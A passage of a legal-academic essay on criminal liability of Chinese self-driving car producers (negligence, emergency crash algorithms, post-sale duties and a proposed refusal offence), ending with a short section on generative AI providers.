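The usual defence is that nobody can foresee what an opaque algorithm will do. Wei replies that the algorithm is opaque to customers but not to its makers, and that experts can trace its decisions by analysing the code. This is too optimistic, because a neural network's behaviour depends mostly on numbers learned from data, and reading the code may not show why a car failed to detect a particular pedestrian. Wei argues more convincingly that a producer that cannot explain how its car makes decisions should not be selling it, so the opacity is evidence of a breach.

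The producer also does not have to foresee the exact course of events. Wei borrows an example from the Japanese scholar Nishida Noriyuki, in which a guest smoking in bed starts a fire in a hotel without sprinklers, and 32 people die. The manager only had to foresee that people might die if a fire broke out, not how it would start. By the same reasoning, the makers of Lin's car only had to foresee that it might fail to tell a pedestrian from the background.

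Wei tests the theory on two invented crashes, each based on a real one. In the first, a car fails to detect a pedestrian whose white clothes match the sky, as in the death of Joshua Brown, whose Tesla hit a white lorry in 2016. Tesla improved its detection software soon afterwards, and Wei infers that it could have done so before the crash. But Tesla used data that it collected after the crash, so the improvement does not show what a careful engineer would have known before it. In the second, a car mistakes a dark-skinned pedestrian for the road surface. Wei argues that producers could foresee this because a 2018 study of face recognition had found more errors on darker skin. Researchers measured a similar gap in pedestrian detection, of 5 percent, only after the real crash behind this example. The 2018 study was an indirect warning because it tested a different task, but it gave carmakers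 a reason to test their own systems.

Pi rejects this way of convicting producers because a producer knows that its cars may go wrong but cannot foresee a particular crash. Convicting it on a vague sense of unease would come close to punishing it for the result alone. Zhou Mingchuan agrees, arguing that a producer foresees a rate of accidents, while only someone at the scene can foresee that a particular car is about to hit a child. Zhou Mingchuan would therefore convict producers only of the substandard product offence, and have those who were merely careless pay civil damages.

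In *人工智能时代的过失犯论* ("Theory of Negligence in the Era of Artificial Intelligence"), Tsinghua University professor Zhou Guangquan (2026) tries to define a standard of foresight between predicting a particular crash and feeling a vague unease. The central question is whether the people who design and make a system could effectively control its risks. They must collect information about those risks and plan reasonable measures against them in advance, given the technology of the day. They need only have foreseen a danger of low certainty, though Zhou also wants courts to limit punishment. Under this test, the designers of Lin's car would struggle to avoid liability if they never tested it on dark clothes at dusk. Pi's remark that engineers know about the problem of dim light supports the same conclusion.

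Negligence law therefore reaches further than Pi allows, at least for defects that were in the car when it was sold. But Wei would acquit a producer that proves it met all the relevant standards, even if those standards are lax. Wei also assumes that the car follows its preset program, so the theory does not cover what a car learns after sale. Articles 233 and 235, like Article 133, do not provide for convicting entities, so a court could convict an engineer or a manager but not the company. Wei does not settle which person in the company should be liable, and where hundreds of people worked on the software, there may be no one a court could convict.

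Assisted driving raises the same question while the human is still at the wheel. *论智能辅助场景下交通事故的刑事责任*, an article on crashes with driver assistance, argues for charging carmakers and AI suppliers with negligently causing death or injury, and drivers with the traffic casualty offence. If both were careless, it proposes limiting the makers' liability by applying the higher thresholds of the traffic offence to them. Otherwise, an engineer could unfairly receive a longer sentence than the driver for the same death, because negligently causing death normally carries three to seven years under Article 233.

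### Level 3 cars and the traffic law revision

Pi wanted Level 3 cars used only for experiments and for training software, because people who seldom drive lose the skill to handle an emergency, and staying alert without driving tires them more than it helps them. But Xinhua's *China enhances legal framework for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported in August that the first batch of Level 3 cars was running on public roads in designated areas. Level 2 assistance, which still requires a human to drive, had reached 70.5 percent of passenger vehicles, so for now most crashes that involve automation will raise the questions about assisted driving.

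The legislature is also revising the Road Traffic Safety Law. The draft had its first reading on 25 August 2026 and was open for public comment until 26 September, according to MLex's *China seeks feedback on road-safety law revision covering autonomous vehicles* (2026). If a car commits a traffic violation while driving itself, its producer or importer would be responsible. A company that believes the violation was unrelated to the self-driving function would have to prove it, as Wu Wei (2026) explained in *道路交通安全法拟修订，自动驾驶汽车道路交通安全制度将写入法律*. Cars with only driver assistance would stay under the ordinary rules.

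Zheng Zhifeng, a law professor at Southwest University of Political Science and Law, told Liu Yan (*为自动驾驶划定安全红线*, 2026) that rules based on a driver's fault no longer suit a car that the system drives. Pi holds a similar view, and the draft would shift responsibility in the direction Pi wants.

It would not settle who is guilty of the woman's death. A prosecutor could argue that the producer of Lin's car is now responsible for traffic violations, which would supply the first element of the traffic casualty offence that Pi found missing. But accepting a penalty for a violation does not make the producer the driver, and Article 133 would still apply only to natural persons. The reversed burden of proof would not help the prosecutor either, because it concerns traffic violations, and in a criminal trial the prosecution has to prove guilt.

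## The proposed duty on producers to keep AI systems safe in use

The producer of an ordinary car is responsible for how it is built, and the driver for what happens on the road. At Levels 4 and 5 of driving automation there is no longer a human driver, and Pi would make the producer responsible for both.

The duty rests on the principle that whoever controls a risk must answer for it and for any harm that results. Pi quotes the German scholar Urs Kindhäuser, who holds that responsibility for an event goes with control over it. The producer creates the danger and can still access the car over the network long after the sale. In Pi's view, nobody else, including the authorities, has such direct control.

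Pi calls this "moderate" responsibility. He argues that the law should divide duties according to each party's connection to the risk, ability to control it and position in society. It should not expose producers to unlimited liability, because that would delay the introduction of self-driving cars. The principle works less well where control is shared. Pi treats the producer as a single party, and the article does not explain how to divide the duty if a carmaker buys its driving software from another company and both can change it remotely.

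### Code that decides whom to endanger

Suppose a lorry overturns in front of a Level 4 car that cannot stop in time. The car's passenger will probably die if it stays in its lane, but it will kill a pedestrian if it swerves onto the pavement. A human driver would react on the spot, whereas the car follows a routine that the producer wrote in advance. The pedestrian's death would therefore result from a deliberate decision by the producer, perhaps made years earlier, and the producer would need a defence.

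One candidate is necessity. Thomas Weigend argues that the law should judge the choices programmed into a self-driving car as it would judge a driver's. He would have the car save the larger number of people, and choose at random between equal numbers outside it. The same rules would apply between passengers and people outside, except that passengers could choose to save themselves when the numbers were equal. German law excuses people who break the law to save themselves or someone close to them. A carmaker does not have such a close relationship with its customers, but Weigend would excuse it by analogy if its cars put passengers first.

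Pi replies that the producer faces no present danger when it programs the car. Its engineers have time to think and are under no compulsion. The company is also reducing its own legal risk and making the car easier to sell. Weigend concedes part of this, that a programmer coolly distributes chances of survival among abstract people, while a driver sees the people in front of the car. Pi adds that Chinese courts could not in practice acquit a producer on an excuse that is not in the criminal code.

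The point about timing is open to doubt. Chu Chencheng (2018), in *自动汽车程序设计中解决“电车难题”的刑法正当性* ("The Criminal-Law Justification for Solving the 'Trolley Problem' in Programming Self-Driving Cars"), compares the program to broken glass on top of a wall. The owner puts the glass there in advance, but it can still count as defence against a present attack because it only takes effect when a thief climbs over. Cai Mengjian (2022), in *碰撞困境中自动驾驶的刑事正当化理论剖析* ("An Analysis of Criminal Justification Theories for Automated Driving in Collision Dilemmas"), gives the example of an electric fence and would assess whether there is danger at the moment the car swerves.

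They are probably right about timing, but the glass cuts a thief, whereas the car kills someone who did nothing wrong. Chu also rejects necessity, because under the prevailing view one life may not be weighed against another. The producer cannot avoid liability by programming the car to sacrifice its passenger, even one who agreed to this when buying the car, since consent does not excuse an intentional killing. Chu concludes that every possible program would be criminal under these rules, and so looks for a different defence.

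That defence is permitted risk, the doctrine that some dangerous activities are lawful because society accepts their risk in return for their benefits. Eric Hilgendorf rejects choosing whom to save by comparing the number of lives, but argues that a producer does not breach its duty of care by selling a system that unavoidably kills in very rare cases. Chu sets three tests: the activity must be widespread, it must benefit society, and society must accept it. The legislature must also set a duty of care, with limits on how often a car may face such a choice and how much it may harm outsiders.

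Chu cites a 2016 survey of 451 people, published in *Science*, as evidence on acceptance. With one passenger and one pedestrian at risk, 75 percent wanted the car to protect the passenger. That share fell to 50 percent with five pedestrians. With a hundred, about 80 percent wanted the car to save the pedestrians. Fewer than 30 percent said they would buy a car that sacrificed its driver.

Pi rejects this defence too, because most scholars confine permitted risk to negligence, and a producer writes its emergency routines deliberately. Pi also disputes that the deaths would be very rare, pointing to a growing number of serious crashes. That is weak evidence, because crashes increase as more cars are on the road, and few crashes involve a choice between victims.

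Pi's main objection is that the arrangement would be unfair, because producers would take most of the gain and users some of it, while the public would suffer the harm. Pi therefore doubts that society would ever accept it. This overlooks that pedestrians also gain if self-driving cars hit fewer of them, but it exposes an inconsistency in Chu's argument. Chu denies that the emergency routine reduces risk, on the grounds that the fall in road deaths comes from the car as a whole and not from the routine that kills the pedestrian. Yet Chu then counts the benefits of the whole car in the routine's favour, even though a car that simply braked would bring nearly all of them.

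### Two rules that put the public first

Pi wants the state to write a binding safety standard for emergency algorithms, with at least two rules.

1. The car must not divert danger to the public. If an emergency threatens the people inside, it may not steer at pedestrians or at vehicles that are driving normally and not competing with it for right of way.
2. The car must not actively choose to sacrifice the public. If someone will be hurt whatever it does, it may not pick outsiders in order to save its occupants. Nor may it choose between groups of outsiders.

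If there are people or vehicles in every lane, the car must slow down and stop in its own lane as safely as it can. In the lorry example, it would brake and its passenger might die. The rules would allow it to steer onto an empty verge. But if there were five people ahead and one in the next lane, it would stay in its lane and brake towards the five.

Many people will find that last result hard to accept. Pi defends it partly on the practical ground that cars cannot, at an acceptable cost, reliably count likely victims, estimate their injuries or recognise who is old or disabled. Weigend's rules depend on such counts, whereas Pi's mostly require the car to detect whether the space beside it is clear. Pi also expects producers to make their cars safer for everyone once they can no longer protect customers by shifting harm to other people. That is plausible, but judging by the survey's figures,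 such cars might be hard to sell.

Cai reaches a similar position through the doctrine of necessity. In Cai's view, a self-driving school bus carrying 40 children may not swerve and kill one person on the pavement, because that person has no duty to bear the danger. But Cai would let a car hit someone who created the danger, such as by putting an obstacle in the road. Pi makes no such exception. Cai's version is fairer to passengers, but the car would have to determine who was at fault in a fraction of a second, which is harder than counting people.

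Under Pi's scheme, a producer that follows the standard makes its cars lawfully. If one of those cars brakes in its lane and still kills someone, the state has in effect accepted that death in return for the benefits of the technology. This is close to permitted risk under another name, especially as Chu also requires the legislature to set the rules. Pi and Chu still disagree about whom the car may endanger. Pi also insists that meeting the standard makes only the production lawful, and that the producer remains responsible for what happens afterwards.

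### Duties after the sale

The producer's first duty once a car is in use is to supervise its software. It must monitor how the algorithms behave on the road and block any change that has not gone through legal review and authorisation. It must also keep improving the car's responses to different situations, write and test new emergency routines, put them through review and release them as updates.

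The second duty requires the producer to monitor the car remotely or intervene if it detects a serious danger or someone in the car presses an emergency button. Pi gives this job to the "dispatcher", a role in the Chinese standard on levels of automation. If the car failed to start its emergency routine, the dispatcher would use a remote safety program to bring it to a safe state. The standard describes a dispatcher as someone who activates the driving system but does not carry out the driving task, so the law would have to redefine the role.

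Pi also wants a national regulator for algorithm safety, because the threat of punishment after an accident is not enough. The regulator would supervise and test the algorithms in self-driving cars and other AI products before and during use.

Pi's proposed crime of refusal would enforce the producer's duties. The idea is older than the article on cars, which cites pages 164 and 165 of Pi's 2018 article for it. Yu Chong also cites the 2018 article when calling for safety control throughout the development, supply and use of AI.

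### Lin's crash under the new scheme

Assuming Lin's car was a Level 4 car, Pi's two rules would not have helped the woman it killed. The car misidentified her as a shadow, so no choice between victims arose.

A prosecutor would first check the car against the national safety standard. If the car failed and the producer knew it, the substandard product offence would apply, as it does now. If the car passed, the prosecutor would look at what the producer did after the sale.

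Suppose that other cars of the same model had been recording near misses with darkly dressed pedestrians for months. A producer that monitored its cars properly would have noticed the pattern and prepared an update. If the producer saw the records and did nothing, a court could convict it under the proposed duty, finding that it had refused to perform the duty and that the death made the circumstances serious. As Pi reads existing law, a court could not convict the producer on that basis now.

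Remote intervention would probably not have saved the woman, because the car raised no alarm. Even in the Uber crash in Arizona, where the system detected the danger, a dispatcher would have had too little time. A dispatcher is more useful when the danger develops slowly, for example when a car stops on a railway crossing.

### What counts as refusal

If the woman's death was the first sign of the problem, the case against the producer would be much weaker. The difference would depend partly on how closely the new offence followed Article 286-1, the offence for internet companies. Pi does not mention that provision in the article on cars, so any link between it and the new offence is inferred from their similar wording.

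The link matters because Article 286-1 requires a regulator to order corrections before a refusal can be a crime. If the legislature copied this requirement, a carmaker would commit no offence until it had defied an order. The first death would usually go unpunished, and several more might too if the regulator was slow. But Pi does not mention an order. The offence could also cover a producer that knows its duty and ignores it without being told to act, for example by never setting up monitoring. In that case even a first accident could lead to a conviction.

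Pi's wording also leaves open whether a producer is liable only if harm occurs. The article first makes the producer liable if "serious consequences" follow, and on the next page if the "circumstances" are serious. The first version seems to require actual harm. Under the second, a court might convict a company that ignored repeated warnings even if no one had died. Pi criticised the term "circumstances" as vague in the internet offences, but does not define it here or propose a penalty.

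On either reading, a refusal must be knowing. A producer that never thought to test whether its cars detect people in dark clothes at dusk has not refused to do anything, and Pi treats the substandard product offence as intentional too. A scheme meant to cover the whole life of the car would therefore leave out ordinary carelessness, which may be the most common kind of fault. Prosecutors would still need the general negligence offences, which Pi is reluctant to apply to producers and which do not apply to companies.

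Acquitting a producer is easier to defend when nobody could have found the fault. Wei would not convict makers who had done what they could to avoid danger if the car then developed a fault that they could not foresee or that existing technology could not fix. Huang Chenchen (2020), in *论人工智能缺陷产品生产者的刑事责任* ("On the Criminal Liability of Producers of Defective AI Products"), adds that this excuse ends once the defect becomes known, after which the producer must act to prevent further harm. There may therefore be no criminal liability for a first accident, but it alerts the producer to the defect and so triggers this duty.

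### Locking the software

Pi's demand for closed control of the algorithms is hard to reconcile with Pi's own objection that disabling a car's learning would slow the technology down. The new scheme requires much the same thing, because the producer must prevent the system from learning and deciding on its own. A car that rewrites its emergency routines after sale would count as a substandard product.

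The conflict is smaller if the ban covers only unreviewed changes. Cars could go on collecting data while the producer trained a new version centrally, tested it and sent it to every vehicle, so learning would continue under the producer's control. Huang describes Tesla doing roughly this after Joshua Brown's death, when it sent its improved detection software to every car that used the system.

Some of the risk would remain, because reviews take time. If Lin's producer had an update ready and the regulator took three months to approve it, the cars would keep failing to detect pedestrians during that time. The regulator would need a fast procedure for urgent repairs, or the producer would have to switch off the automatic mode while it waited.

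Locking the software also affects Pi's argument that what a car learns after delivery can break the causal link between the producer and a crash. Once the law requires the producer to prevent such learning, a harmful change no longer breaks that link, but is evidence that the producer failed in its duty.

### Whether a new offence is necessary

Huang argues that courts can already convict producers of existing offences for failing to act after a sale, because producers have a duty to prevent harm from their products. Huang bases this duty on the producer's control over the danger. The maker of an ordinary car has only indirect control, through knowing about a defect that buyers do not know about, but the maker of an AI product has direct control through a central server. Huang concludes that the AI producer must remotely disable a dangerous system and repair it. Huang would also require updates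 when the technology has improved, even if no defect is known.

Huang also sets limits that Pi's scheme lacks. The producer is not liable if a user alters the software, or crashes after unlocking a function the producer had disabled. It is not liable for a hacker's changes either, unless it neglected to build in protection.

This is a serious challenge to Pi because both writers base the duty on control and list similar duties. If Huang is right, the new offence would partly repeat existing law. But scholars disagree about the theory behind Huang's duty, and a court would still have to match the omission to a particular offence. Huang notes that where the offence does not cover companies, an official interpretation still allows courts to punish the individuals who organised, planned or carried out the harmful act. A statute that listed the duties and stated that companies can commit the offence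 would be clearer for producers and easier for courts to apply.

Neither proposal settles whether producers must share what they learn from accidents. Huang leaves the question open because sharing the data would help other companies fix the same fault but may reveal trade secrets. The regulator Pi proposes could address this problem by collecting the data and warning other producers.

Yu Chong would rely more on companies' own systems for preventing crime. Each company would analyse the risks of its products, make senior managers responsible, train its staff, protect internal reporting and have outsiders check the results. A company that did this properly could receive a lighter punishment or none. Yu considers Article 286-1 useful because it puts pressure on internet companies to set up such systems.

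Compliance therefore works better alongside Pi's offence than in place of it. A company has little reason to build an expensive compliance system unless it fears prosecution, and a working system would be good evidence that it had not refused its duties. But courts might accept a well-written plan that nobody followed. Yu would count only plans that companies carry out, though prosecutors may struggle to check this from outside.

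Sabine Gless, Emily Silverman and Weigend want to limit criminal liability. They argue that a society which welcomes the convenience and safety of self-driving cars should also accept that, in rare cases, a machine's unexpected behaviour will harm someone at random. Pi replies that the public will not trade lives for convenience, but this does not address the possibility that the cars will also save lives. The argument for restraint is most persuasive where a careful producer could not have prevented the death, and Pi's offence would not apply there anyway. It is much less persuasive where the producer knew of a fault and did not fix it.

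### Providers of generative AI

Chinese scholars have begun to discuss similar duties for chatbots and other systems that generate content. A search found no text by Pi on such systems.

Liu Jie (2024), in *ChatGPT类生成式人工智能产品提供者之刑事责任* ("Criminal Liability of Providers of ChatGPT-Type Generative AI Products"), proposes a "moderate" safety management duty that begins once the product is on the market. A provider should generally not face criminal liability for releasing a product that met the relevant standards and had no defect detectable by the science of the time, but it might face liability if it later breached its duty to manage the product safely. Liu Jie would also narrow the circumstances in which a provider commits the offence of assisting crime on information networks.

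Fang Huiying (2024), in *类ChatGPT系统的刑事风险与治理路径* ("Criminal Risks of ChatGPT-Like Systems and Paths to Governing Them"), is more cautious. Fang agrees that developers must try to foresee and prevent criminal output, but would rely first on companies' plans and administrative supervision, and use criminal law only where these fail. *基于ChatGPT的弱人工智能体犯罪刑法规制原则的确立与适用*, an article on principles for regulating crime that involves weak AI, favours prosecuting negligence. It would judge foreseeability by the technology of the time, and treat the promises a developer makes about its product as a source of the developer's duty of care.

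A provider that runs a chatbot on its own servers can change it at least as easily as a carmaker can update a car, so a duty based on control is easy to justify. It is harder to define what the duty should require, because the same chatbot answer may be harmless to one user and help another commit a crime, whereas a car that hits a pedestrian has plainly failed. Fang would hold users responsible when they deliberately induce a system to produce criminal content, and a court would then have to decide how much of that misuse the provider should have prevented.
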